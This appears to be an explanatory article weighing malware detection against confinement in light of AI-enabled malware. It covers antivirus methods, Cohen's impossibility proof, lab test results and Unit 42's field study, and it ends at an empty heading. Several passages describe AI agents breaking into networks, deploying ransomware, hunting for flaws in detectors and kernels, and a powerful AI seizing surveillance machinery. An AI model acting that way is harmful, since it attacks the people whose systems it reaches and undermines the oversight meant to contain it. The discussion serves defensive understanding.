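# Detection or confinement as the defence against AI-enabled malware

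## What is the choice between detecting malware and confining it?

Malware is software that works against the person whose device runs it, such as by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom, spying, or giving someone else control of the machine. Defenders fight it with detection and confinement. Detection means examining programs and files and blocking those judged malicious, as antivirus software does on a Windows computer. Confinement means limiting every program, malicious or not, to the files, devices and services that the user or the system has allowed it to use, as app permissions do on a phone. Most devices use both. How much to rely on each is an old question that has come up again because AI models can now write malicious programs and carry out attacks, sometimes with little human direction.

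Suppose someone searches the web for a free image editor and installs the first result on an ordinary desktop computer. The editor works, but it also copies the passwords saved in the browser and sends them to a stranger's server.

A scanner could stop this in a few ways. The editor's installer is an artefact, which in detection means a file, script or other object that a detector examines and labels good or bad. If an analyst has already studied this editor, the scanner may hold a signature for it, which is a stored pattern such as a sequence of bytes or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). If nobody has studied it, the scanner can look for suspicious features, such as code scrambled to make it hard to read, though honest companies scramble code too. The scanner can also watch the editor run and raise an alarm if the editor opens the browser's password store, which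 an image editor has no reason to do. To stop the theft, each of these methods has to identify the editor as bad before it sends the passwords out.

Now suppose that nothing ever judges whether the editor is malicious. On a system that confines programs, the editor starts with access to its own folder and little else. When the user wants to open a photograph, the operating system shows a window listing the files and gives the editor only the one the user picks. The password-stealing code still runs, but it gets no passwords because the editor can't open the browser's files. With a network connection, the editor could still send away the photographs it received, or it could draw a fake login box and wait for the user to type. If someone gave it access to the whole home folder, confinement would protect very little.

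In a similar case in 2025, Google ads led people to AppSuite PDF Editor, a free program that looked legitimate but silently installed a password stealer on Windows machines, as Sushmita Shetty of the security company Sophos describes in *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course*. The campaign seems to have begun on 26 June. According to WithSecure's *TamperedChef*, the attackers activated the hidden code only on 21 August and released versions without it a few days later. So for about eight weeks there was no theft for a security product to detect. Reputable software can also turn malicious after a scanner has correctly passed it at installation. In November 2026 Cocolas, in *Attackers turn NIKKE's game launcher into malware*, described how attackers remotely instructed a popular game's launcher to download and run a credential stealer.

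### Ambient authority, least privilege and blast radius

The unconfined editor can read the browser's passwords because it runs under the user's account, and the user may read them. This is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and illustrates it with a world that has doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. File permissions on Unix work like this. A program names the file it wants without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails. In discussions of malware, the term usually just means the power a program gets by running as a given user, which is the sense that matters for the editor. The editor can read the passwords without exploiting any flaw in the operating system.

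Ambient authority largely determines the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one program or account. An attacker who takes over the unconfined editor can reach the user's documents, saved passwords and any backup disk that is plugged in, while one who takes over the confined editor can reach only a folder and a few photographs.

Limiting the damage a program can do is an old goal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason it gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It adds that least privilege leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, and helps designers decide where to put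 internal barriers.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, bears more directly on the choice between detection and confinement. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that excludes tends to allow something it should have blocked, which goes unnoticed in normal use. For example, a user won't notice when a scanner misses malware in the image editor, but will soon complain if a confinement rule is so tight that the editor can't save its work. Visible failures are safer, but an annoyed user may turn the protection off. Saltzer and Schroeder also included ease of use among the eight principles, so that people would routinely apply protection correctly.

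They also saw that confinement is weak wherever all users share and depend on the same mechanism, because that mechanism is a possible path between them, so designers should keep such mechanisms few. The largest is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces confinement and which every program relies on. A flaw in the kernel can let a confined program out, which security researchers call a sandbox escape.

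Saltzer and Schroeder discussed detection more briefly and less favourably. They compared the proposal to record break-ins reliably, instead of preventing them, to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get the papers but has to wreck the cabinet, so the owner finds out. They thought the comparison fails for computers because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

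In the 1975 glossary, "confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The modern meaning is weaker, requiring only that a program can reach nothing beyond what it holds. An image editor that holds one photograph and a network connection is confined in the modern sense but not in the older one, because it can send the photograph anywhere.

The word "sandbox" is confusing because it names a tool of each defence. An analysis sandbox is an isolated machine in which a detector runs a suspect file, watches what it does and gives a verdict. In confinement, a sandbox restricts a program that the user runs every day, whether or not the program is malicious, and gives no verdict. Even specialists use the word in both senses. In *The dark side of whitelisting*, the veteran antivirus researcher Bontchev (2007) first lists sandboxing among the techniques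 that help scanners cope with fast-changing malware, and later recommends it as a way to isolate troublesome programs. From here on, "sandbox" alone means confinement.

### Ranum's objection and the replies

Classic antivirus software detects bad artefacts by comparing files with a list of known malware, and blocks any that match. Modern products also block programs based on their behaviour while running, and some isolate programs they cannot classify. Bontchev complained in 2007 that outsiders took "anti-virus" to mean only scanners, although he had listed seven main types of antivirus program more than a decade earlier. Scanners were nonetheless the type that people bought and critics targeted.

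The best-known argument against detection is Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, ranked "default permit" first, which means allowing everything except what someone has marked as dangerous. Second was "enumerating badness", which means listing every bad thing in order to block it. A typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate applications. He argued that tracking the 30 and refusing to run anything else would be far less work, and would also stop malware that nobody had yet seen. He saw the need for regular signature updates as a sign of the underlying problem, because it commits the defender to an arms race in which the attacker moves first. His alternative was "default deny", which means listing what is good and refusing the rest. He reported using it for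 a bank's website, where any request that did not match a complete list of well-formed addresses went to a locked-down server. He said the site had held up well, but this is a single anecdote about a system he designed himself.

Bontchev replies that one machine may hold only 30 good programs, but a company that sells a list of good programs has to cover every customer's 30. Bit9, which was trying to do this, had 2.7 billion files on its list and was aiming for 10 billion. Microsoft, IBM, SourceForge and Mozilla together produced about 1.35 million new executable files a day, while antivirus companies faced some 5,000 new malicious programs a month (he evidently did not count every changed version that does the same thing). Users could instead keep their own lists, but they would then have to judge each new program themselves, and Bontchev observes that if they could do that reliably, they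 would not get infected.

Both men count correctly, but they count different things. In a comment on Schneier's *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011), Kurt Wismer pointed out that the good programs one person installs should be compared with the malware that person encounters, and the world's malware with the world's good software. Neither comparison produces Ranum's lopsided ratio.

The more common defence of scanners is practical. A scanner blocks only what is on its list of known malware, so it breaks few programs and asks almost nothing of the user. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Is Antivirus Dead?*, written as a counterpoint to Ranum, concedes that signatures do nothing against a virus too new to have one, but still calls antivirus cheap, easy and effective. He expected ordinary users to dismiss a warning that a program was not on the approved list, or to wonder why their computer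 was broken. Bontchev largely agrees, with less enthusiasm. He calls scanners the weakest kind of protection from malware, and says they succeeded because people understand the result, which is either "infected" or "not infected".

Ranum's cure, a list of approved programs, decides only which programs may run. The user wanted the image editor, so they would have approved it and given it access to the whole account. Confinement applies default deny to what each program may touch after it starts, so it does not depend on the user having judged the editor correctly. It also addresses one of Bontchev's better objections to approved lists, that they cannot stop a booby-trapped document from taking over an approved word processor and doing whatever the user may do. If the word processor can reach only the open document, the attacker gains much less from the takeover.

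Confinement also has a theoretical advantage, because it does not require deciding whether a program is legitimate. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it performs only legitimate actions, and Bontchev notes that the proof shows how to build, for any proposed method, a program on which it gives the wrong answer. Practical scanners are used despite occasional mistakes, as spam filters are. Confinement still requires someone to decide what each program may access, and that decision can also be wrong.

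### Three kinds of AI-enabled malware

The term "AI-enabled malware" covers malware that a model wrote, malware that calls a model while it runs, and malware that an AI agent deploys. These types challenge detection and confinement in different ways, and treating them as one has confused the debate unnecessarily.

Malware written by a model may be quite ordinary once it is running, but AI increases the supply. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), argues that computers have separated having a skill from being able to do what the skill allows, and that AI is widening the gap quickly. More people can attack, and many of them never went through the training that tends to instil professional norms. More authors, and variants that are easier to produce, make signatures less effective, because signatures work only on malware that somebody has already seen. But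 mass-produced variants are older than language models. In 2007 the servers behind a family of Trojan horses called Storm made a new version for each download, about 54,000 in a single week by Bontchev's account, and antivirus companies adapted. A confined program gains no extra access from having been written by a model.

Malware that calls a model while it runs doesn't have to contain its harmful instructions when a scanner examines it, because the model can supply them later and word them differently on each machine. But the program needs access to a model, either over the network or on the device. A detector can watch for that access, and a sandbox can block it, at least for programs with no legitimate need to go online.

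When an AI agent deploys the malware, the agent is a bigger concern than the file. If one approach fails, it can try another, faster and more cheaply than any human crew could. Schneier writes that current models can break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction. AI-enabled malware of this kind is the most likely to trouble both detection and confinement, because an agent that can look for flaws in software can also look for them in the detector and the kernel. The same ability lets defenders find and repair those flaws first, and it is far from clear which side gains more.

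### Where people stand

Some people think existing detection is enough, because malware written by an AI model still has to open the password store or encrypt files, and products that watch for those acts will catch it. Others want architecture to come first because, as Ranum argues, a defence that must recognise each new threat is always behind. A larger group says both are needed. Schneier thinks it "almost always more secure to do both", and Bontchev recommended combining scanners, integrity checks, behaviour blockers, firewalls, sandboxing, encryption and backups, though he admitted that this was wishful thinking for most users. Still others object that neither defence addresses stolen accounts. An attacker who logs in with a valid password may never run a malicious program on the victim's computer, so there may be no malware to detect or confine.

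Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He was responding to a scenario about superintelligent AI rather than to ordinary malware, but the slogan fits the case for confining malware fairly well. He objects that hunting requires a dominant power with universal surveillance, and that a powerful AI could take over that machinery and use it to attack. A malware scanner also has wide access to the machine it monitors, and an attacker who takes over the scanner gains that access. Buterin counts the spread of sandboxing among his reasons for optimism, and expects defenders to have the advantage in the end.

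Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that armour is better where there is a choice, but said that sometimes there is none. Societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, he argued, because making everyone wear body armour would not be feasible. For software, whether confinement is feasible depends on the device. Phone makers routinely confine every app, while many desktop programs still run with all of the user's authority.

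## How does antivirus software decide that a file is malicious?

Antivirus software puts a new file through a series of checks, from quick comparisons with known malware to close observation of the running program. It blocks the file when one check, or several together, gives strong enough evidence that the file is malicious. Most modern products include the same basic kinds of checks, but they differ in the specific checks they use and the order they run them in. Vendors keep the details vague so that attackers can't prepare for them.

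Suppose someone downloads the free image editor from the earlier example onto a Windows computer with up-to-date antivirus software. The installer is new, and no security company has examined it.

### Comparing the file with known malware

The product first computes the installer's hash and looks it up in lists of known good and known bad files, kept partly on the computer and partly on the vendor's servers. This takes a fraction of a second and rarely causes a false alarm, because two different files practically never share a modern hash. A vendor can add a hash within minutes of deciding that a file is bad. But changing a single byte changes the whole hash, so the lookup matches only exact copies. It would have missed the Storm Trojan horse every time, because the Storm servers made a new version for each download. The new installer's hash is on neither list.

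Next the product searches the file for patterns that analysts chose because they recur across versions of the same malware. Many analysts write such patterns in YARA, a free tool with its own small language. This toy rule would flag an imaginary and harmless program:

```
rule Toy_Banana_Editor
{
    strings:
        $greeting = "Welcome to Banana Editor"
        $bytes = { 42 41 4E 41 4E 41 }
    condition:
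        filesize < 5MB and all of them
}
```

The rule matches any file under five megabytes that contains both the greeting and the six listed bytes, which spell "BANANA". Everything else in the file can change, so one rule can cover thousands of variants. It can also match an innocent file, such as a plain-text review that contains the greeting and "BANANA" in capitals. It misses any variant whose author has rewritten, compressed or encrypted the part that the rule describes. An analyst with a sample can often write a rule in an hour or two, and the vendor can send it out the same day after testing it on a large collection of clean files.

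Fuzzy hashing detects resemblance by giving similar files similar values, whereas ordinary hashing gives them completely different ones. A common method cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece and joins the results, so an edit in one place changes only part of the value. If the editor's makers had changed little more than the name and server address of an older password stealer, this check would probably reveal the connection. It fails when two programs do the same thing but have few bytes in common, which happens easily if one is compressed. It can also mislead, because legitimate programs built with the same installer tool resemble each other. Vendors can add a new fuzzy hash about as fast as an ordinary one.

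### Judging a file that resembles nothing known

Heuristic detection, unlike the checks so far, doesn't depend on somebody having caught related malware before. The product looks for suspicious features, such as scrambled code, a program with a document's icon, or an image editor that requests system functions it shouldn't need. Many products also briefly run the start of the program in a small emulator, so that compressed code unpacks itself and the other checks can examine the result. Each feature is weak evidence, since legitimate programs can have it too, and a malicious program with ordinary-looking code may show none of them. Vendors change heuristics more cautiously than hashes, because one careless change can flag thousands of legitimate programs.

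A machine-learning classifier does similar work, but the vendor's computers derive the weights from examples. The vendor takes millions of files that it has already labelled good or bad, reduces each one to a list of numbers describing features such as its size, the system functions it uses and how random its bytes are, and trains the classifier on these lists. The classifier then gives each new file a score, and the product blocks the file if the score exceeds a threshold. This can catch malware from a family that no analyst has seen. The classifier also learns coincidental patterns. If the malware in the training data often used a certain compression tool, a harmless program that uses the same tool will get a higher score. The image editor might get a low score, because most of its code does edit images. Retraining and testing a classifier can take days or weeks, though the vendor can adjust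 the threshold or add an exception much sooner.

Besides the file's contents, the product checks its reputation, which includes where it came from, how many other customers have it, how long ago it first appeared and which company, if any, signed it. Code signing, which is unrelated to the malware signatures described earlier, means that a publisher signs a program with a secret key so that anyone can verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. This doesn't prove good intentions, because criminals steal keys or register companies to get their own, and the hijacked launcher of the game NIKKE came from a reputable publisher. Reputation checks also work against small honest developers, whose new programs have few users. Reputation data can change from minute to minute, but it usually takes longer for anyone to discover that a key is in the wrong hands and revoke it.

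Much of this analysis now happens on vendors' servers, partly for speed. *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that compares security products, adds that attackers find it harder to adapt to rules they can't download and study. The laboratory also found that a few products catch some malware only while offline. It suggests that their local heuristics may be more aggressive then, and warns that false alarms can also rise because the products can't check the online list of good files.

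### Watching the program run

If the installer still looks only mildly suspicious, the product may upload it to an analysis sandbox, where the vendor runs it for a few minutes and records which files it opens, which settings it changes and which servers it contacts. Scrambled code is less of an obstacle here because the program has to unscramble the code before running it. Vendors can revise the rules for interpreting these records within hours.

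The analysis can miss malicious behaviour because it covers only what the program does during those minutes on that machine. Some malware waits until the analysis is over. Some checks for signs that no real person uses the computer and does nothing malicious if it finds them. Some stays inactive until its operators send an instruction or it reaches a particular victim. Vendors respond by making their machines look used, speeding up the clock, running files for longer and treating any check for a sandbox as suspicious. These measures would not reliably have exposed AppSuite PDF Editor, whose operators waited about eight weeks before activating the theft.

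If the installer passes, the user runs it and behavioural detection begins. The product records events such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening, and compares their sequence with patterns typical of malware. Once running, the editor opens the browser's password store and contacts an unfamiliar server. These actions give the product its first direct evidence of the crime on the victim's machine, no matter how new the file is or who or what wrote it.

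But stealing a password may take less than a second, and the password can't be made secret again. Ransomware is an easier target because it has to encrypt thousands of files. A product that stops it after the first fifty has saved most of them, and some products can restore those fifty from copies. Behavioural detection also misses malware that acts slowly or does only what legitimate programs do, such as uploading a photograph. Vendors can send out new behavioural rules within hours, but they have reason to release them in stages because a faulty update to software with such deep access can crash the computers it protects.

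### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) proved that no program could replace all these checks and always be right. Cohen had built an experimental virus in 1983 and, with permission, released it on a shared Unix system. In each of five attacks, it gained complete control within an hour. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly modified copy of itself.

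The proof supposes that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". Now someone writes a program, here called Contrary, that contains a copy of the detector and works as follows:

1. Contrary runs the detector on Contrary's own code.
2. If the answer is "virus", Contrary stops without infecting anything.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", Contrary infects another program.

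Contrary never infects anything if the detector labels it a virus, and it infects a program if the detector labels it harmless, so both labels are wrong. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a list of patterns.

Cohen used the same argument to show that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are variants of one virus. He extended the result to behavioural detection with the example of a compiler, which turns a programmer's source text into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, and its behaviour looks the same whether the purpose is legitimate or malicious. To recognise an attack, a detector would have to determine whether the source text is malicious, which is the problem he had just proved unsolvable.

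This is less damaging to antivirus software than it sounds, because the theorem only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It sets no minimum error rate for the programs that people actually meet. Contrary is a very odd program, because it does nothing if a scanner flags it. The scanner's mistake is then a false alarm about a program that no honest person needs. A detector can also avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a detector that blocks every program misses no viruses, but it blocks all the harmless programs too.

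Cohen wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme", and suggested flagging actions that are rare in normal use, even if this caused some false alarms and missed some viruses. He also saw that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. His claim about particular viruses was slightly too strong. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs his theorem with a later one, which shows that some viruses change as they spread in a way that no error-free detector can follow, even one written specially for them. Like Cohen's theorem, this one rules out only error-free detection. Scanners usually fail for more ordinary reasons, such as having only half a second to check a file or no earlier examples of similar malware.

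### Why confinement avoids the limit

Cohen's conclusion was unfavourable to detection. The only policy he considered provably safe was isolation, with no sharing between users, but he thought that unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Confinement is a compromise in which programs share only what someone has allowed.

Cohen's proof doesn't apply to confinement, which only has to solve an easier problem. When the image editor tries to open the password store, the operating system checks whether the editor has been granted access to that file. This check is a lookup, which always finishes with a definite answer and doesn't depend on what the program is for. Contrary can examine the rules and try to do the opposite, but to infect another program it must request permission to modify that program's file, and the system refuses because Contrary has no such grant.

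In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a system can enforce in this way. (He is a Cornell computer scientist, not the Bruce Schneier who defended antivirus software against Ranum.) He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can use what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different data. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite step that nothing the program does afterwards could make acceptable. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. An example is "The editor may not open files outside its folder". As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, the sequence of actions has to be enough to determine whether the program complied.

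Schneider's example of a slightly richer rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "has read nothing", where the program may send freely. When the program first reads a file, the monitor moves to "has read something", and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send. Applied to the image editor, this rule would prevent the theft of a photograph that the user had opened, but it would also break a legitimate button for sharing photographs online.

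A monitor that watches a single run of a program can't precisely enforce the rule that private information must not leak. If a photo editor sends the number 7, that number reveals something about the photograph only if a different photograph could have led the editor to send a different number, and a single run can't show that. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless sending. It also can't guarantee that a program will eventually get a resource it needs, because however long the program has waited, the resource might still arrive.

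Schneider's result also holds only if the monitor catches every relevant action and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. He warned that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". On ordinary devices the kernel meets these conditions reasonably well and with little overhead, because programs already have to go through it to open a file. In a sandbox escape, one of these conditions has failed.

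By Schneider's definition, a behavioural detector that stops programs is a monitor, just as a sandbox is, but the two enforce different kinds of rule. A sandbox can enforce a precise rule, such as "only the browser may read the password store". A detector tries to enforce a rule like "no program may read the password store maliciously", which is imprecise because a legitimate password manager and a password-stealing program can perform exactly the same read. Under confinement, whoever grants the permissions has to judge which access is legitimate.

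### Why most alarms can be false

Most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector can be false. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner detects 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. It will catch 99 malicious files, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean files. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,100 alarms will be true.

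Catching more malware would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. A scanner that found all 100 malicious files would add only one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, since it would leave about 100 false alarms and make about half of all alarms true. Vendors therefore often set their thresholds to let some malware through, and they put great effort into lists of known good files, which leave the classifier fewer clean files to flag by mistake.

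Running a second check on the flagged files also helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 true alarms and one false one, but miss one more malicious file. Real checks are not independent, however. A compressed installer from an unknown developer is unusual by the standards of the heuristics, the classifier and the reputation check, so it may fail all three even if the developer is honest.

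The scanner in this example would look very accurate in a laboratory test. On 10,000 malicious files and 10,000 clean ones, it would raise 9,900 true alarms and ten false ones.

### How well products do in tests

In March 2026 AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products with 10,000 malicious files on Windows 11. Each product scanned the files without an internet connection and then with one, and the testers ran any files the scans had missed.

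| Product | Detected by scan, offline | Detected by scan, online | Stopped overall, including after launch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft Defender | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

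On average, the online scans missed about 320 of the 10,000 files, but the products stopped all but 21 of those when the files ran. The late checks therefore catch many of the files that the scans miss, especially for Panda, which missed 1,180 files in the scan but let only 83 succeed. Panda also raised by far the most false alarms. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), no product is immune to them. The laboratory's report doesn't give the number of clean files it used, so a reader can't turn 54 false alarms into a rate or repeat the calculation about the million files.

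Business products do about as well. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), 16 of them stopped between 96% and 100% of 1,000 malicious files, and none flagged common business software. Elastic, the only one to reach 100%, was one of three products with a "high" number of false alarms (31 to 65) on other software. Its vendor had set the malware threshold to "aggressive" for the test. AV-Comparatives lets vendors configure their business products because some arrive with every protection turned off, and it publishes the settings. A company that keeps the defaults might get much less protection than the published score indicates.

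The same test included 200 attacks from the web, and Bitdefender and Elastic stopped them all, but even a product with a true miss rate of 1.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reported a best protection rate of 99.8% by June, after 400 cases, which is consistent with a single miss. Other laboratories also report near-perfect scores. The German laboratory AV-TEST tried nearly 25,000 samples, and Selinger (2026) called the results impressive in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*. In August AV-TEST (2026) gave Acronis, AhnLab and Avast, the first three products on its alphabetical list, full marks for protection, performance and usability.

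These good results make it hard to argue that detection simply doesn't work, but they mostly cover common malware that has been around for a while. AV-Comparatives made its consumer test harder by removing some of the samples that every product caught. However, it stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and ran the test in early March, so vendors had about a month to learn about each one. The image editor, by contrast, does most of its damage in its first days. The 20 products are also less varied than they look. Ten use detection engines from just three companies, so a file that gets past one engine may get past several brands.

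Test results also depend on how the tester defines success. AV-Comparatives counts a miss when a product fails to prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time. This rule is sensible for ransomware, but its meaning is less clear for a password stealer, which can do its harm without changing anything on the computer.

Some tests come closer to a real intrusion. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025) put each of 12 products through 50 attack scenarios, covering a first foothold on one computer, spread through the network and the breach of something valuable. In the following year's round, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). The laboratory's *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) separates immediate alerts from records of an attack that an analyst would have to search for. The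 difference matters a great deal to a small business or a family, which has no analyst. The test also includes harmless administrative work, to see which products raise alarms about it.

Vendors can also decline to be tested. The American non-profit MITRE (2025) tests security products by imitating the methods of known criminal and espionage groups, and its 2025 round included attacks on cloud services for the first time. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 the year before, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among those absent. SentinelOne said it wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*. Vendors that do take part may oversell their results. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that a vendor claiming 100%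 has probably shown only the flattering parts, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a contest.

The largest omission is an attacker who adapts to the product. The British laboratory SE Labs includes targeted attacks, but says in its statement in AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) that they use well-established techniques. A criminal can buy the same antivirus product and keep changing a program until it passes, and an AI model can produce the variants. A score of 99.79% on last month's malware doesn't measure how long it would take to find a variant that passes.

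## What has AI-enabled malware done so far?

Until mid-2025, AI-enabled malware was rare on real victims' computers, and one large security company's products raised an alert about every example it found there. Reports from 2026 describe more capable attacks. Malware played only a small part in many of these attacks, because AI agents did much of the work using stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools. All this evidence comes from the field rather than from laboratory tests of rewritten malware.

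### Malware that a model wrote

The most useful count comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products to businesses. Unit 42 collected 405 files from its own analysis sandbox, published research and VirusTotal, a website that runs many scanners on any file a visitor uploads. It then searched records from customers' computers for the files' hashes and found only 12 of the 405 (3%), all of which had set off alerts. About 15 to 20 of the 405 appeared in separate records of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent for sandbox analysis.

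Unit 42 found no evidence that the remaining 97% had reached a customer. Many were researchers' demonstrations, including ransomware that directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Others came from companies testing their own defences, or were ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Unit 42 had counted anything with a connection to AI.

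The 12 files that did reach customers belonged to five families.

| Family | Files | What it was | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | 8 | Ransomware | Several researchers think a model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Fake recipe app that installed a backdoor | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster | 1 | Backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write installers like it |
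| Rhadamanthys | 1 | Program that steals information | Arrived through a chain of infection that used AI |
| Unnamed library file | 1 | Imitation of part of a Chinese security product | Arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

Unit 42's text counts seven FunkSec variants, but its list of hashes has eight, and the total reaches 12 only with eight.

FunkSec's author compiled the seven variants between 1 and 6 January 2025, under project names such as Darkzone and Darkfunk. The variants used similar methods, including turning off Windows Defender, deleting the backup copies that Windows keeps and replacing the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Unit 42 thinks seven builds in six days suggest that a model helped. The pace alone seems like weak evidence, since a programmer fixing bugs can easily compile a program several times a day, and the Storm servers made variants far faster without a language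 model. A model might have let the author make bigger changes between builds, but Unit 42 doesn't measure how much the builds differ.

Palo Alto's analysis sandbox classified all seven new FunkSec builds as malware, and Cortex XDR, which protects individual computers, raised an alert for every variant that ran. Each variant still had to do conspicuous things to the computer, so a behavioural detector had much the same evidence every time. However, an alert about a running program isn't quite the same as prevention. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked every sample but doesn't give the time between launch and block, which matters a lot because ransomware can encrypt files in that time.

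Recipe Lister spread furthest, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off over 9,600 alerts. The app carried a signature from a company called Global Tech Allies Ltd., which at first suppressed static detection, the checks that examine a file without running it. The app then raised suspicion because the signer was uncommon among the organisation's programs and the file's contents looked almost perfectly random, as compressed or encrypted data does. The analysis sandbox then ran the app and returned the verdict that triggered the block. According to Unit 42, the app never ran successfully on a protected computer. The certificate behind the signature is no longer valid.

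The early suspicion came from a reputation check and a heuristic, which flagged the file's rare signer and random-looking contents. Unit 42 credits this to "behavioral analytics", but both are properties of the file and don't depend on what it does when it runs. The analysis sandbox then confirmed the suspicion by monitoring the app's behaviour. Recipe Lister is a good example of several checks making up for one that failed, but it is poor evidence about AI because nothing in Unit 42's account indicates that a model wrote it.

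### How far to trust the Unit 42 result

Unit 42's conclusion that "the AI component does not evade detection" is much broader than its evidence. Eight of the 12 files are versions of one ransomware program, so the sample is closer to five separate tests than 12. A product that missed a third of all new families would still detect all five about one time in eight. FunkSec is the only family for which Unit 42 cites other researchers' judgement that a model wrote the malicious code. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five families as calling a model while running or as the work of an AI agent.

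Unit 42's data are also old. It published in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. They end just as researchers were finding the first malware that calls a model, and months before the agent-run attacks described below.

The 3% figure probably understates how much of this malware was in use. Unit 42 searched by hash, so it would have missed a customer who encountered a slightly different variant of one of the 405 files. The search also covered only organisations that buy Palo Alto's products. If a government used a program against only a few foreign ministries, it might never appear in these records.

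A bigger gap is that malware can't enter the collection until somebody recognises its connection with AI. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explained that tidy comments and emojis can reveal that a model wrote a script, but compiling the code removes the comments. To her knowledge, she had not analysed any malware in her current job that AI had written completely. The collection therefore over-represents malware whose authors left clues, and nobody knows how well detectors work against malware from more careful authors.

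Companies that run AI models can see some of the AI-written malware that researchers miss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the users of 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Many of them may never have deployed what they made, but 560 accounts at a single provider suggest that researchers have recognised only a small part of the AI-written malware that exists.

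Palo Alto Networks also profits from the conclusion, since it sells the detection that Unit 42 praises in the study. That is a reason for caution, but the result still has some value because the search could have exposed misses, meaning files that were on a customer's computer without an alert. Unit 42 also published the 12 hashes, so competitors can check its verdicts.

Attackers have since used models to disguise malicious code as well as to write it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected links to Russia. Both contain a lot of code that does nothing useful, probably to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks in 32 places whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments marking the unused blocks of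 code, which made the disguise fairly obvious to Google's analysts. Google does not report how often either program got past a detector.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

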